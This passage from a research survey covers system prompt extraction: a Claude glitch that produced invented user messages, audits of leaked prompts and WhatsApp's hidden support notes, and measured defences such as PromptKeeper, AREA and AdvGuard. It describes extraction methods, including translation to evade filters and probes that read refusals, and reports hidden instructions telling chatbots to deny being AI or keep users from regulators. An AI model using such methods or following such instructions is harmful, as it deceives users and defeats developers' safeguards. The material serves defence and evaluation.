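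This is good evidence against a template leak, at least for those openings. The end of the user's message and the start of Claude's should both be marked in the context, yet Claude wrote as if there were no boundary between them. Ye and colleagues found that models judge who is speaking largely by how the text sounds, which would help explain this, since a row of hyphens gives little sign of who wrote it.

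Context made a large difference. When a sentence of ordinary prose broke off mid-word, Claude pointed out that it seemed incomplete in all twelve trials, but it continued text cut off in the same way inside a document header. On Anthropic's API, the row of hyphens produced documents in 7 to 10 of 12 calls without a system prompt. After the blogger added a line saying that Claude was chatting with a user, it produced none in 24. (The true rate could still be as high as 12 percent.)

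A system prompt that only called Claude a helpful assistant made no clear difference, with 9 documents in 12 calls. Letting the model reason before answering did not help by itself either, with 10 documents in 12 calls. Using both reduced the count to 1 document in 12 calls.

The effect can also occur in ordinary chatbots, although Austin's Nerdy Things takes the hyphen result to mean that they are safe from it. Nicholls and others produced it in Claude's own app, which has a long system prompt. Their messages mostly used words that pointed to missing text, so a result for a bare row of hyphens may not apply to them.

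### Markers in Claude's replies

About 1 percent of the blog's replies contained what looked like a real marker. One reply opened with a visible tag for the model's private reasoning, although the blogger had switched reasoning off. Twice, Claude opened such a tag partway through a reply and reasoned about the text above it as if a user had sent it. In one of these replies, it wrote a message about learning to make mooncakes for a grandmother, stopped mid-sentence, and then gave the imagined user advice on the dough.

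These replies don't show what Claude's markers are. A visible tag may be ordinary text, since a server would normally act on a real special token or hide it. Tags for reasoning are also common in open-weight formats and in text about language models, so Claude could have produced one without copying anything. The evidence in Nicholls's collection is weaker still, because many of his messages contained an opening reasoning tag, which Claude could copy or close.

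In the blog's tests, the server sometimes withheld text that the model had written. Of the 720 calls to Anthropic's API, 10.7 percent ended in a refusal, and some of these replies displayed a single character although the usage count recorded 45 to 70 output tokens. The blogger attributes this to a content filter, not to the handling of special tokens, but it still shows that the visible reply on a closed service can differ from what the model wrote.

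### Leaked data or text completion?

Many people who saw the replies suspected a leak. In *Opus 5 Glitch Text*, an early forum report, the poster at first thought Claude was showing him other users' prompts. Some replies did look like prompts. One that Nicholls received asked for a darker version of a story about a duck, with the writer's name at the end. Others looked like private letters to "Dario and Amanda", meaning Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, and Amanda Askell, who works on Claude's character. Armbruster, in *Exploring the "Dario and Amanda" Prompt*, called hallucination "almost certainly" the right explanation, after considering whether these were chat logs from Anthropic's employees.

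The letters are the weakest evidence for a leak. Zvi reports in *AI #179 Part 2* that people got replies like these by sending messages that already contained the two names. Both names belong to public figures, and a model asked to continue a letter to Anthropic's chief executive will naturally write about Anthropic.

A leak could also have come from other people's conversations or from Claude's own context. If the server had mixed up conversations, the text should have belonged to strangers. But the replies Nicholls received were full of details about his own work, friends and family, which Claude's app had placed in the context from his saved memory. This text was hidden, though he could look it up. Claude rearranged the details in its replies, for example by writing him a rejection letter for a study he had never done.

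If Claude had instead memorized private messages in training, identical requests should sometimes have returned nearly identical text, as they did with the soul document. In the blog's study, Claude wrote several stories called "The Cartographer's Confession", but no two had the same text. This is evidence against long memorized passages, but it doesn't rule out an occasional memorized sentence. Neither Nicholls nor the forum poster reports anyone recognizing a private message as their own.

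Text completion explains more of what people saw. A chat model is trained on many user messages, so it can write a convincing one without remembering any in particular. Nicholls found words Claude often uses, such as "load-bearing" and "genuinely", in messages supposedly written by users. The forum poster noticed the same habits, although one commenter thought the writing felt more human than Claude's.

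Nicholls and the forum poster also each asked Claude about a strange reply it had given, and Claude insisted that the user had written it. That fits text completion, since the reply sounded like a user's message and Claude attributed it to the user despite the markers around it.

The themes are harder to explain. Many of the shared replies dealt with delusions, self-harm or attempts to break Claude's rules. One commenter suggested that these themes reflected a safety-related stage of training. Zvi quotes a similar guess, along with an observation that other Claude models don't return to such themes in the same way. The forum poster thought people were more likely to share disturbing replies than recipes. Nicholls's collection can't show which explanation is right, because his saved memory was largely about his research on AI and delusions.

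Apart from the blog's study, nearly all of this evidence is anecdotal. One forum user reported success about 70 percent of the time, while another failed more than 30 times in Claude's app and then succeeded through the API. A third compared accounts and suspected that some accounts could not produce the behaviour at all. Some failures happened because people used the wrong kind of dash.

Users reported the same behaviour in Opus 4.8 and Fable 5, another Anthropic model. Nicholls could no longer trigger it reliably in Opus 5 after 2 August, which may mean Anthropic fixed it. He found no public comment from the company, and according to Zvi, its published evaluation of Opus 5 missed the behaviour.

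The speaker labels in Claude's replies varied, but they should have been the same each time if Claude had been copying them from its context format. One reply to Nicholls used "Human" and "Assistant", the labels that Anthropic's older API required and its public documentation explained. In *Opus 5 Glitch Text*, a commenter who had mostly asked for transcripts received one with numbered turns for "User" and "Assistant", and another with both names in lower case.

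## What does a leaked prompt or format expose?

The consequences of a leak depend on what the developer put into the context. The railway company's imaginary prompt contained a ban on refunds, which customers would soon discover anyway, and a staff discount code, which could cost the company money. If the company developed its chatbot further, the context might hold all six kinds of content below, listed roughly by how much direct damage a stranger could do with them.

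| Content | Railway example | What someone could do with it |
|---|---|---|
| Rules of conduct | Never offer refunds | Find out how the chatbot treats customers, and complain about it |
| Product instructions | Ask for the travel date before suggesting a train | Learn to use the service better |
| Tool descriptions | A function that looks up a booking by its number | Learn what the chatbot can do, and perhaps misuse it |
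| Commercial know-how | A well-tested method for combining cheap tickets | Build a rival service |
| Personal data | A customer's name and last five trips | Learn about the customer, if someone else sees the reply |
| Credentials | The discount code, or a password for the booking database | Use them |

Rules of conduct come first because knowing them rarely lets anyone steal or break anything. But if they work against the chatbot's users, they can be the part of a leak that matters most to the public.

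### Passwords and access rules

OWASP, a non-profit that publishes lists of common software risks, says developers should not treat a system prompt as a secret or a security control. This advice appears in *LLM07:2025 System Prompt Leakage*, an entry in its list of ten risks for applications built on language models.

If a prompt contains a database password, anyone who extracts the prompt can use the password outside the chatbot. OWASP regards the leak as a lesser problem than the developer's mistake of putting the password in the prompt. The audit by Zoppi Serpa and colleagues supports this view, since most of the models revealed a code they had been instructed to protect. OWASP doesn't estimate how many real prompts contain credentials.

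Leaked access rules are less obviously harmful. OWASP gives the example of a bank chatbot whose prompt limits customers to $5,000 in transfers a day and $10,000 in total loans. It warns that attackers could use this information to get around the limits. That would work only if the bank relied on the model to enforce them, and in that case a customer might exceed them just by asking, without having read the prompt. If the bank's own software enforces the limits, the attacker learns only two numbers that the bank probably tells its customers anyway.

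### Personal data

When a chatbot repeats a user's saved memory, the danger is that the text reaches someone else, since the user learns nothing new from it. People post odd chatbot replies online, and these can contain private details, as some of Nicholls's did. An attacker may also get an AI agent to send private material out, as Ye and colleagues did in their tests.

A developer could also mistakenly write one person's details into a prompt that serves every user. Any successful extraction would then expose those details to a stranger.

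### Help with later attacks

OWASP also describes an attacker who extracts a prompt that forbids offensive content, external links and running code. Knowing these rules, the attacker writes a prompt injection, which is text meant to make the model follow the attacker's instructions instead of the developer's. The injection lets the attacker run code through the application.

This could happen, but OWASP presents it as a scenario and doesn't measure how much the extracted prompt helps. It also gives a reason to expect the help to be modest, since attackers can work out most of an application's rules by trying things and watching what it refuses. To measure the effect, researchers would have to attack the same application with and without its prompt and compare

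P(success | prompt known) − P(success | prompt unknown).

There is little evidence that knowing a prompt's rules makes later attacks more successful. The extraction rates in earlier sections don't measure this, because they count recovered texts and not what anyone did with them afterwards.

Tool descriptions probably help an attacker more than rules about tone or length do. Someone who learns that an assistant can send email can try to make it do so. OWASP gives the example of a prompt that names the type of database behind a tool, which lets an attacker look for that database's known weaknesses.

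Some companies publish this information. As Willison notes, Gemini CLI, Codex CLI and Vibe, a programming assistant from the French company Mistral, are open source. Attackers can read the prompts and tool descriptions for Gemini CLI and Vibe in the public code, and the companies evidently accept that. But these programs run on the user's machine, where a prompt is hard to hide. Anthropic had decided not to publish Claude Code's prompt, but Willison captured it by intercepting the program's traffic. These cases are therefore weaker evidence about a customer-service chatbot that runs entirely on a company's servers.

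As for context formats, someone who knows the role markers may find it easier to forge the source of a message.

### Copying a product

The more of a product's value lies in its prompt, the more a competitor gains from a leak. The prompt may hold most of the value of ChatGPT's study mode, which OpenAI launched in July 2025 to guide students towards an answer instead of simply giving it. OpenAI said the feature ran on custom system instructions written with teachers, scientists and education experts.

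Willison recovered the fairly short instructions on launch day, getting the same text from several different requests. The model must find out what the student already knows, ask questions, give hints, check that the student understands each hard part and, above all, not do the student's work. Anyone could paste these instructions into another chatbot and get something similar without paying for the experts. Willison found it striking that OpenAI could create an entire feature by writing instructions.

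By contrast, Google and Mistral let competitors reuse the code of their open-source programming assistants, Gemini CLI and Vibe, including the prompts. Presumably this does them little harm because the programs are mainly a way to use the companies' models, which a competitor can't get by copying a prompt.

Custom GPTs and the bots on Poe are probably closer to study mode, since their builders use models that anyone else can use too.

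Researchers could estimate the prompt's share of the value by having users rate three versions of a product without knowing which is which: the bare model, the same model with the leaked prompt, and the real product. If q is the average rating, the share is

(q_copy − q_bare) / (q_product − q_bare).

Suppose users give the bare model 4 out of 10, the copy 5 and the real railway chatbot 9. The prompt then accounts for only a fifth of the improvement. The rest might come from live train times, which the copy doesn't have. For a bot that writes birthday poems, the prompt's share could be close to 100 percent.

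A high share would still overstate the loss in some cases. A competitor who copies a prompt can't tell which rules matter and which were added to fix a problem in a model the competitor doesn't use. The original builder also knows when to change the rules.

### What users learn from hidden rules

A leaked prompt can help customers as well as competitors. Willison calls hidden prompts a "missing manual" because they often explain a product better than its documentation does. In June 2025, for example, Anthropic let people build small apps in Claude that could send requests to Claude. The details were in a tool description that users couldn't see. Willison extracted it and found limits that anyone building such an app needed to know about. The new function handled only text and did not remember earlier requests, so an app had to resend the whole conversation each time.

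The Washington Post article based on the texts Johnson had recovered brought hidden prompts to a wider public in May 2026. According to in.gr's account of the article, most of the instructions concerned the chatbots' personalities or company policy. Tool descriptions can still take up most of the words, as in the Claude prompt that Breunig counted, because one description can be longer than dozens of rules.

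Many of the rules were mundane. Claude was told not to reproduce even a verse of song lyrics, and ChatGPT was told to avoid certain stock phrases. Codex was told not to mention goblins, raccoons, pigeons or other creatures unless they were clearly relevant. OpenAI apparently added that rule after users noticed that ChatGPT kept mentioning goblins. Willison had already quoted the rule in April from OpenAI's own Codex instructions, so at least this one is genuine.

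According to in.gr, the article's larger point was that a company can change a chatbot's behaviour quickly and cheaply by editing its prompt, without training the model again. RC Trust (2026), a German research centre whose researcher Anna Neumann spoke to the Post, describes an interactive part of the article where readers could edit a system prompt and watch the answers change. This is more informative than a list of rules, which doesn't show how closely the model follows them.

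Johnson told the Post that a model is sometimes not really honest with its users because its instructions tell it not to be. The bans on lyrics and goblins aren't evidence of this, so support for his claim would have to come from other rules.

Neumann and two colleagues also studied what people think of system prompts, by analysing 1,309 real prompts and running user studies. In the user studies, 89 percent of participants wanted more transparency and 79 percent wanted some control over the prompts. Participants gave these answers when researchers raised the subject, so the figures don't measure how many people would read a prompt of 27,000 words.

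### An audit of 88 prompts

In *AISPA*, Lin, Zhu and colleagues (2026) audited the system prompts of 88 commercial AI products for hidden instructions that work against users. They report finding at least one such instruction in 34 of the products (38.6 percent).

They divided each prompt into short passages, usually single sentences, and left out those that only made the product work. They labeled the rest as protective or problematic in eight areas:

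- being open about being an AI
- truthfulness
- privacy
- safe use of tools
- the user's control over what happens
- handling of unsafe requests
- prevention of harm
- fairness

Claude Opus 4.6 proposed the labels, six trained annotators checked them, and three experts made the final decisions. A passage counted as problematic only if all three agreed. They set aside another 29 passages as borderline, including one that told a chatbot never to suggest ending the conversation.

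The passages they did label problematic include an instruction never to admit to being an AI language model. Another is an instruction to work a user's personal information subtly into replies without ever disclosing its use. A third is an instruction for a program to assume that a command succeeded if it saw no output. Users would have good reason to want to know about any of these.

Others are more debatable. The largest group of problematic instructions, found in 18.2 percent of products, concerned users' control. Lin and colleagues attribute this mostly to programming assistants and agents whose prompts told them to act without asking for confirmation. Some users choose such tools because they don't want to approve every step.

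The number of instructions audited is unclear. The abstract gives 3,249, but the description of the data gives 2,420 labels on 1,818 passages, since one passage can have labels in several areas. Adding the borderline cases doesn't account for the difference, and the paper doesn't explain it. Of the 2,420 labels, 74 (about 3 percent) were problematic.

Both percentages are correct, but they give very different impressions because a typical product in the audit had dozens of labels, and one problematic label among many good ones was enough to put it in the 40 percent. The problematic labels were also somewhat concentrated in certain products. If the 74 had been spread at random across the 88 products, about 57 percent of the products would have had at least one, rather than 40 percent. Venice, the extreme case, averaged three problematic labels per product and only two protective ones.

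Anthropic scored best, with an average of 62.3 protective labels and 0.1 problematic ones per product. Its own model, Claude, did the first round of labelling, which could have favoured prompts written in a style familiar to it, though human reviewers could reject its proposed labels and add passages it had missed. Longer prompts also have more text to label, which affects both this comparison and the trend over time. From 2024 to the end of 2025, the average number of protective labels rose from 15.0 to 38.4, but the average prompt grew from about 9,000 characters to more than 30,000, so the number of protective labels per thousand characters fell from about 1.7 to at most 1.3.

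The share of products with a problematic instruction fell from 67 percent in the first quarter of 2025 to 19 percent in the third, then rose to 29 percent in the fourth. With so few products per quarter, the last change could easily be due to chance.

Lin and colleagues took their prompts from six public GitHub collections of leaked or officially disclosed prompts rather than extracting any themselves, which limits how far the results can be trusted. The collections' maintainers said they repeated each extraction in separate chats and checked that the text was plausible for the product, but a model can also repeat an invented prompt consistently.

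As a further check, the researchers looked for the same product in the other five collections. They found a match for 50 of the 88 prompts, but only 22 overlapped by more than 70 percent. The other 38 had no match, so readers have to take the maintainers' word that they are authentic. A low overlap doesn't prove that a text is fake, because prompts change and some collections leave out the tools. The text for Claude Opus 4.6, for example, had 102,000 characters in the audit and 237,000 in another collection. A high overlap is also weak evidence of authenticity if one collection copied from another.

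Invented system prompts would probably inflate the count of protective instructions more than the count of problematic ones. Models that make up a system prompt tend to write sensible rules about safety and helpfulness, which the auditors would have labeled protective. They are less likely to invent a problematic instruction, such as an order to hide the use of personal data.

The collections are not a representative sample either. Lin and colleagues note that they may overrepresent products whose prompts are easy to extract. They also include several generations of the same product, so the 37 general-purpose chatbots have only 13 names. Early versions of Grok, with four and six problematic labels, count alongside Grok 4, which had none. The 40 percent is therefore not a good estimate for the products people use today.

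### What Grok's instructions showed in 2025

A chatbot's instructions can help explain its behavior, but only up to a point, as the case of Grok shows. When Grok produced antisemitic posts in July 2025, xAI was already publishing its prompts, so outsiders could look there for a cause. Willison's best guess was a pair of published instructions, one to assume that viewpoints from the media were biased and the other not to avoid politically incorrect claims if they were well supported.

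xAI instead blamed unpublished lines, including the one about not being afraid to offend people. An accurate extraction during the incident could have shown those lines to the public before the company did.

Even the relevant lines of a prompt may explain only part of what happened. Willison quotes a programmer, Ian Bicking, who objected that a small change to the prompt doesn't make other models praise Nazis. If he is right, the model's training must have made the behaviour possible, even if the prompt triggered it.

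In the same month, users found that Grok 4 sometimes searched for Elon Musk's posts before answering a controversial question. An extracted prompt would probably not have revealed this behaviour, which users discovered because they could see the searches. According to xAI, the model reasoned that it had no opinions of its own as an AI, so it looked up what the company or Musk might have said. xAI responded by adding an instruction to the prompt that Grok should rely on its own analysis, not on the stated beliefs of Musk, xAI or earlier versions of Grok. Johnson's collection later included a similar rule for politically controversial questions.

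Other Grok prompts that became public in 2025 described characters for the chatbot to play. Lin and colleagues cite one that told it to act as a "crazy conspiracist" who believes that a secret global cabal controls the world. That instruction directly explains the chatbot's behaviour. Whether the character deceives anyone depends on what xAI told users about it.

Prompts can also matter in court. Lin and colleagues mention that a Shanghai court sent two developers to prison after finding that they had rewritten an AI companion app's system prompts to get around its ethical limits. A user who saw only the app's replies could not have shown that the developers did this deliberately.

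### WhatsApp's support rules

In October 2026, rules of this kind came to light without anyone questioning a chatbot. *WhatsApp's Hidden Notes Told AI Not to Recommend a Regulator* (Saltman, 2026) describes how Saltman's company, Redact, found them in the code of WhatsApp's help pages. Browsers did not display the text, but anyone who opened a page's source code could read it. Redact checked 545 pages and found 102 hidden blocks on 80 of them.

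All but two of the blocks were harmless. One of the two was on the page about deleting an account, which requires the app, the user's main phone and a working number. For people who had lost access, the hidden note told the AI to explain that WhatsApp automatically deletes inactive accounts, after 120 days in most countries and 365 in the United States. It also said not to recommend contacting any data protection authority or regulator. The other note told the AI not to refer to privacy laws when a user mentioned a lawyer, a court or legal action, even if the user brought those laws up.

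WhatsApp's privacy policy for Europe says users can complain to a regulator. Saltman's company sells tools for deleting personal content, so it has an interest in the subject. But the contrast doesn't depend on his opinion, because both texts came from WhatsApp.

WhatsApp did not dispute that the notes were real. According to Infobae's *Un fallo expuso instrucciones secretas del chatbot de WhatsApp* (2026), which recounts a report by Wired, the company said that the notes were instructions for its support chatbot and that a technical error, since fixed, had exposed them. A spokesman said that WhatsApp wants its support chatbots to give good advice about WhatsApp, not legal advice. That reasonably explains telling a chatbot not to interpret contracts or discuss the company's liability, but it is less convincing for the first note, because telling people that a regulator exists is hardly legal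 advice.

TecnoAndroid's *WhatsApp, il chatbot di supporto aveva 102 istruzioni nascoste* adds some points in the company's favour. WhatsApp may have security reasons not to delete an account by hand when it can't verify who is asking. Some of the notes also protected users, such as one against suggesting that a minor give a false age. The notes are rules WhatsApp prepared and don't record what the chatbot told anyone, and nobody has shown how many users asked about a regulator and got no help.

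This find is much stronger evidence of what a company wrote than most extracted prompts are. The text came from WhatsApp's website, the company confirmed its purpose, and the Internet Archive kept a copy of the account-deletion page from 9 October. The hidden blocks were gone by 18 October.

Extraction might well have missed most of it. If the support chatbot loads a help page only when a conversation calls for it, its context would hold the notes for that topic and not the other hundred or so. A user might have seen the first note only after asking about a lost phone, and the second only after mentioning a lawsuit.

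The notes may also have reached AI systems that WhatsApp did not intend them for. Other companies' chatbots can read web pages to answer questions, and one that fetched the code of the account-deletion page could have read the instruction not to recommend a regulator. According to Infobae, the spokesman did not say whether this had happened or how long the notes had been exposed.

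## What can developers do to prevent extraction, and what does it cost?

Besides relying on the model's training in the instruction hierarchy, a developer who wants to keep a prompt hidden can, for example, put a secrecy rule in the prompt, check replies before users see them, replace the prompt with something unreadable, or watch for users who seem to be trying to extract it. All of these have reduced leaks in at least some tests, but they also have drawbacks, usually worse answers or refusals of harmless requests.

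### Secrecy instructions

The easiest defence is a sentence telling the model not to reveal its instructions. Dong and colleagues found that it made almost no difference on one small model, but Das and colleagues found that it worked much better on some others. GPT-4 and GPT-4.1 revealed none of their prompts with such an instruction, whereas the same requests extracted 29 to 99 percent without it. Gemma-2, a small open-weight model from Google, still revealed 65 to 75 percent with the instruction. Falcon-3 revealed about 1 percent of one set of prompts and 79 percent of another.

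Putting safety instructions both before and after the prompt worked better on Falcon-3, which then leaked at most 6 percent of any set. Gemma-2 still leaked 19 to 68 percent.

These figures probably make the instructions look more effective than they are, because Das and colleagues used the same three kinds of request throughout and did not adapt them to the defence. The table may also repeat one measurement three times for the plain instruction. For each model and set of prompts, all three kinds of request have the same leak rate to two decimal places, such as 6.96 percent, although their rates differ without the instruction.

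Zheng and colleagues tested secrecy instructions on four leading models of early 2026, using known system prompts. They compared prompts with no secrecy instruction, a plain one, and a detailed one that listed extraction techniques and told the model how to recognize and respond to them. They scored the extracted text by how close its meaning was to that of the true prompt.

| Model | No instruction | Plain instruction | Detailed instruction |
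|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.600 | 0.616 | 0.507 |
| GPT-5.2 | 0.783 | 0.754 | 0.612 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.702 | 0.652 | 0.578 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 0.790 | 0.682 | 0.651 |
| Mean | 0.719 | 0.676 | 0.587 |

The plain instruction lowered the mean by 6 percent and the detailed one by 18 percent. Claude's score was 0.016 higher with the plain instruction than without it, which could easily be due to chance.

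Zheng and colleagues conclude from the remaining similarity that attackers can still extract a lot. But a score of 0.587 doesn't mean that 59 percent of the prompt leaked. The researchers based the "true" prompts on the models' descriptions of themselves, so readers would need to know how a model with no hidden prompt scores to interpret the result.

A detailed instruction also takes up space in every context, and it can leak like the rest of the prompt. Yang and colleagues found sensitive internal instructions in 0.8 percent of the leaks they collected from live apps, mostly one platform's rules for resisting attacks. Someone who reads such rules learns which attacks the model has been told to expect.

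To find out why secrecy instructions fail, Yang and colleagues looked inside three small open-weight models. They measured the average attention that the reply's tokens gave to the secrecy instruction, A_def, and to the extraction request, A_adv, and computed

DAR = A_def / (A_def + A_adv).

The ratio tended to be lower when the extraction succeeded, even at the first token of the reply. The paper calls this "attention drift". On average, the request's tokens matched the model's query only slightly better than the instruction's tokens, but attention weights grow exponentially with the match, so this small difference in match produced a large difference in attention.

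This is a plausible account of how a request overrides a rule, but some of the pattern may result from the refusal itself. A model that refuses is acting on the secrecy instruction, so it would probably attend to that instruction more, whatever caused the refusal.

### Filters on the model's replies

A developer can also check each reply before sending it to the user. Das and colleagues tested a filter that replaces a reply with a refusal if the reply contains the whole system prompt or a long enough run of words from it. In most of their tests the filter brought the leak rate below 5 percent, though one kind of request still extracted 32 percent of a set of role descriptions from Llama-3.

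An exact-text filter misses instructions that the chatbot alters in its reply. If the railway chatbot gives its instructions in French, or puts a dash between the letters, no run of words matches the original, and the user can easily reverse the change. PLeak used this weakness on Poe, and people also used it to get Bing Chat's prompt in Japanese.

In *Detecting and Mitigating Query-Based System Prompt Leakage Attacks*, Nayan, Ji and colleagues (2026) tested a filter of this kind on four open-weight models, using attacks from PLeak and from LeakAgent, an AI agent trained to extract private text. Without a defence, the attacks recovered the complete prompt in 74 to 98 percent of cases. The filter cut this to between 9 and 33 percent. But the recovered text still scored 0.33 to 0.63 for similarity in meaning to the true prompt, so the filter removed much more of the wording than of the content.

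Comparing meanings instead of words helps to some extent. *PromptKeeper* (Jiang, Jin and He, 2024) tested a filter that compared the embeddings of the reply and the prompt. The filter missed French translations of the prompt because the embedding model had learned mainly from English text. A better embedding model would fix that, but the developer would still have to decide how much similarity to allow, because a helpful answer about train tickets is bound to resemble a prompt about train tickets.

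### PromptKeeper's statistical test

PromptKeeper, the defence that Jiang and colleagues propose, avoids comparing texts. It tests whether a reply looks like one that the model could have written without the prompt. The test chooses between two hypotheses about a reply r and a prompt p:

H₀: I(r; p) > 0

H₁: I(r; p) = 0

I(r; p) is the mutual information, which measures how much reading the reply reduces a reader's uncertainty about the prompt. Under H₁ the reply gives away nothing. Nobody can compute this quantity directly for a language model, so PromptKeeper uses a number the model produces anyway, the average log-probability of the reply's tokens:

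M(r) = (1/n) × Σᵢ log P(rᵢ | p, q, r₁, …, rᵢ₋₁),

where q is the user's message and n is the number of tokens. When a model copies a prompt that is in its context, each token is easy to predict, so M is close to zero. A reply that owes nothing to the prompt usually has a lower M.

In advance, the developer collects some replies that leak the prompt and others that the model wrote without having it, then fits a bell curve to the M values of each group. For a new reply, PromptKeeper computes

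Λ = g_leak(M) / g_zero(M),

the ratio of the heights of the two curves at that value. It sends the reply only if Λ is below a cutoff c, chosen so that

P(Λ < c | H₀) = α.

Jiang and colleagues mostly set α to 0.05, which should let about one in twenty leaking replies through if real leaks resemble the sample.

Suppose leaking replies have an average M of −0.3, or a typical token probability of 74 percent. Replies written without the prompt average −1.0, or 37 percent, and both groups have a standard deviation of 0.1. The cutoff is then an M of about −0.46. PromptKeeper would hold back a reply with an M of −0.35 and send one with an M of −0.9.

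When a reply fails the test, PromptKeeper has the model answer again with a dummy prompt, which has the same length and language as the real one but contains only general instructions. It does this rather than refuse because refusals can leak information too. Suppose a customer suspects that the railway's discount code is the name of a tree and asks the chatbot to repeat sentences that each name a different tree. If the chatbot repeats the sentences with "oak" and "elm" but refuses the one with "maple", the customer learns the code.

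Jiang and colleagues tested this on Llama-3.1 8B with 79 real prompts from the GPT Store and 16 extraction requests. They scored similarity of meaning out of 100.

| Defence | Similarity to the true prompt |
|---|---|
| None | 91.0 |
| Secrecy instruction | 90.0 |
| Embedding filter | 78.7 |
| PromptKeeper | 73.1 |
| No hidden prompt at all | 73.2 |

The last row is a baseline, which the JustAsk experiment lacks. A model with nothing to reveal scored 73.2, so PromptKeeper left almost no measurable leakage from these requests. A similarity score therefore means little without a baseline. The 73.2 baseline doesn't apply to JustAsk's figures, because the two studies used different embedding models and prompts.

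PromptKeeper needs the probability of every token in the reply. According to Jiang and colleagues, closed models' APIs don't supply enough of this information, so PromptKeeper is a defence for whoever runs the model, not for someone who builds an app on another company's model.

### Learned vectors and proxy text

A model cannot copy the prompt's text if that text is not in the context, and a developer can keep it out by using a soft prompt. A model converts each token into an embedding, a list of numbers, before processing it. A soft prompt is a series of such lists that a computer has adjusted directly, so they don't have to correspond to any words.

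To replace a prompt p with a soft prompt s, the developer collects sample questions q and looks for the s that makes the model answer them as it would with p. In outline, the aim is to minimize

E[D(LM(p, q), LM(s, q))],

where D is again the difference between two distributions of replies, averaged here over the sample questions. The model's own parameters don't change. PromptObfuscation works roughly like this. SysVec, a related method, adds learned vectors to the model's middle layers instead.

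The chatbot becomes less useful where the sample questions don't cover its prompt. Suppose the railway's prompt has a rule about taking bicycles on night trains. If no sample question mentions bicycles, nothing in the training preserves the rule, and the chatbot may give a cyclist the wrong answer.

Yang and colleagues built three AI agents to test PromptObfuscation. It preserved the behaviour of the agent that mainly had to keep to a certain style. The agent with a long, complicated set of rules did much worse, and the one that had to look things up in a collection of documents became unreliable.

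Another method, ProxyPrompt, replaces the prompt with an optimized substitute, which Zheng and colleagues describe as a rewriting that keeps the prompt's function but hides its original wording. This protects a product less if the substitute also works when a competitor pastes it into another chatbot.

Yang and colleagues propose a compromise called AREA, which keeps the readable prompt. It adds a secrecy instruction with a fixed refusal, followed by a few learned vectors. The training adjusts only those vectors, to minimize

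λ_t L_t + λ_b L_b + λ_u L_u.

L_t is low when the first token of the reply attends more to the secrecy instruction than to the user's message. L_b is low when the model answers extraction requests with the fixed refusal, and L_u is low when its answers to ordinary questions stay close to those it gave without the defence. The three λs weight these terms. Training took about nine minutes per prompt on one high-end graphics card, compared with 12 to 39 minutes for the two methods that replace the text.

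AREA came out of the work on attention drift, but its results are not strong evidence for that explanation, because the training also directly teaches the model to refuse. That alone might have produced the results.

### Leakage compared with usefulness

Yang and colleagues compared these defences on 50 publicly shared prompts of the kind found in real apps, not on the 1,200 live apps in their survey. They sent 200 extraction requests to each of three small open-weight models and also prepared about 5,000 ordinary questions. Another model scored the replies from 1 to 10. The table gives the range across the three models, except for PromptObfuscation, which they could run on only two.

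| Defence | Prompt information leaked (lower is better) | Quality of ordinary replies | Consistency with the undefended app |
|---|---|---|---|
| Secrecy instruction | 4.7–6.1 | 6.6–7.6 | 6.6–7.3 |
| Four other changes to the prompt's wording | 5.3–7.1 | 6.0–7.6 | 6.6–7.3 |
| PromptKeeper | 2.5–5.9 | 4.0–5.6 | 4.7–5.8 |
| PromptObfuscation | 1.1 | 4.3–5.3 | 4.5–5.2 |
| SysVec | 1.1–2.0 | 4.0–4.4 | 5.0–5.6 |
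| AREA | 1.4–2.1 | 6.3–7.1 | 6.3–6.9 |

For comparison, an undefended model scored between 6.1 and 7.5 for leakage in a related test with four other kinds of request. Changing the prompt's wording therefore achieved little. Replacing the text stopped nearly all the leaks but lowered the quality of ordinary replies by two or three points, a large loss for users who never tried to extract anything.

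PromptKeeper did much worse here than in its designers' tests. On Llama-3.1 8B, which both studies used, prompts leaked about as much with PromptKeeper as with a secrecy instruction. Yang and colleagues attribute its low usefulness to the variety of their ordinary questions. The answers' values of M varied widely, so PromptKeeper wrongly flagged many harmless replies as leaks and rewrote them with the dummy prompt. Yang and colleagues don't explain the leaks on Llama, but their requests included optimized ones that Jiang and colleagues had not tried.

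AREA has the best balance between leakage and usefulness in the table, but its designers ran the comparison, and they acknowledge that its advantage depends on how one weighs the two. They also tested it against an AI attacker that kept revising its requests. They picked out the attacker's best attempts by comparing them with the true prompt, which a real outsider couldn't do. When they did this, the similarity in meaning between the leaked text and the prompt rose to about 0.67 after 90 rounds. Most of what leaked was paraphrase, which might still be enough to copy an app.

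### Monitoring a whole conversation

The defences so far check each message or reply separately. AdvGuard, built by Nayan and colleagues, also checks for patterns across a user's messages. It uses only those messages, so it needs no access to the system prompt, the replies or the model's parameters.

AdvGuard uses a small language model to score how much each message looks like an extraction attempt, and blocks any that score above 0.8. It then links each remaining message to the most similar earlier one, if the similarity exceeds a threshold derived from 10,000 ordinary queries. Someone who keeps rewording the same request produces a growing cluster of linked messages. AdvGuard adds up the similarities within each cluster and uses a standard statistical test to pick out unusually high totals.

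Someone revising an essay also sends many similar messages, so a high total doesn't prove an attack. AdvGuard therefore uses a neural network, trained on attacks and ordinary conversations, to classify the cluster by how its links are arranged. If the network detects an attack, AdvGuard blocks the rest of the session.

When one message in ten was an attack, AdvGuard caught between 91 and 100 percent of the attacks and wrongly flagged at most 3.4 percent of the ordinary messages. The models revealed the complete prompt in 1 to 9 percent of cases with AdvGuard, down from 74 to 98 percent without it. PromptObfuscation and PromptKeeper did about as well in the same test, so AdvGuard's main advantage is that developers can use it with closed models. AdvGuard took about 33 milliseconds per message.

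False alarms would be a bigger problem in real use, where attacks are presumably much rarer than one message in ten. Suppose 100 of 100,000 messages are extraction attempts, and AdvGuard catches them all but also flags 1 percent of the others. It would then flag 100 attacks and 999 harmless messages, so about nine in ten alarms would be false.

The cluster analysis also starts only once a cluster has 30 messages, and many extractions are over long before that. Most of the captures in the audit by Zoppi Serpa and colleagues took a single message. Only AdvGuard's first stage could have stopped those, and the evidence on how well it works alone is mixed. It caught at least 95 percent of attacks in one test but 69 percent in another, where it also flagged 18 percent of the ordinary messages in one set of conversations.

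All the test messages were in English, but more than half of the audit's successes involved another language. Nayan and colleagues also leave out attackers who spread their requests over several accounts. They expect using several accounts to make extraction slower and more expensive, but an attacker who succeeds with a single message needs only one.

### What ordinary answers give away

Even a perfect filter for copied text would not keep a prompt completely secret, because the prompt affects the model's ordinary answers. The mutual information that PromptKeeper tries to detect can be written as

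I(r; p) = H(p) − H(p | r),

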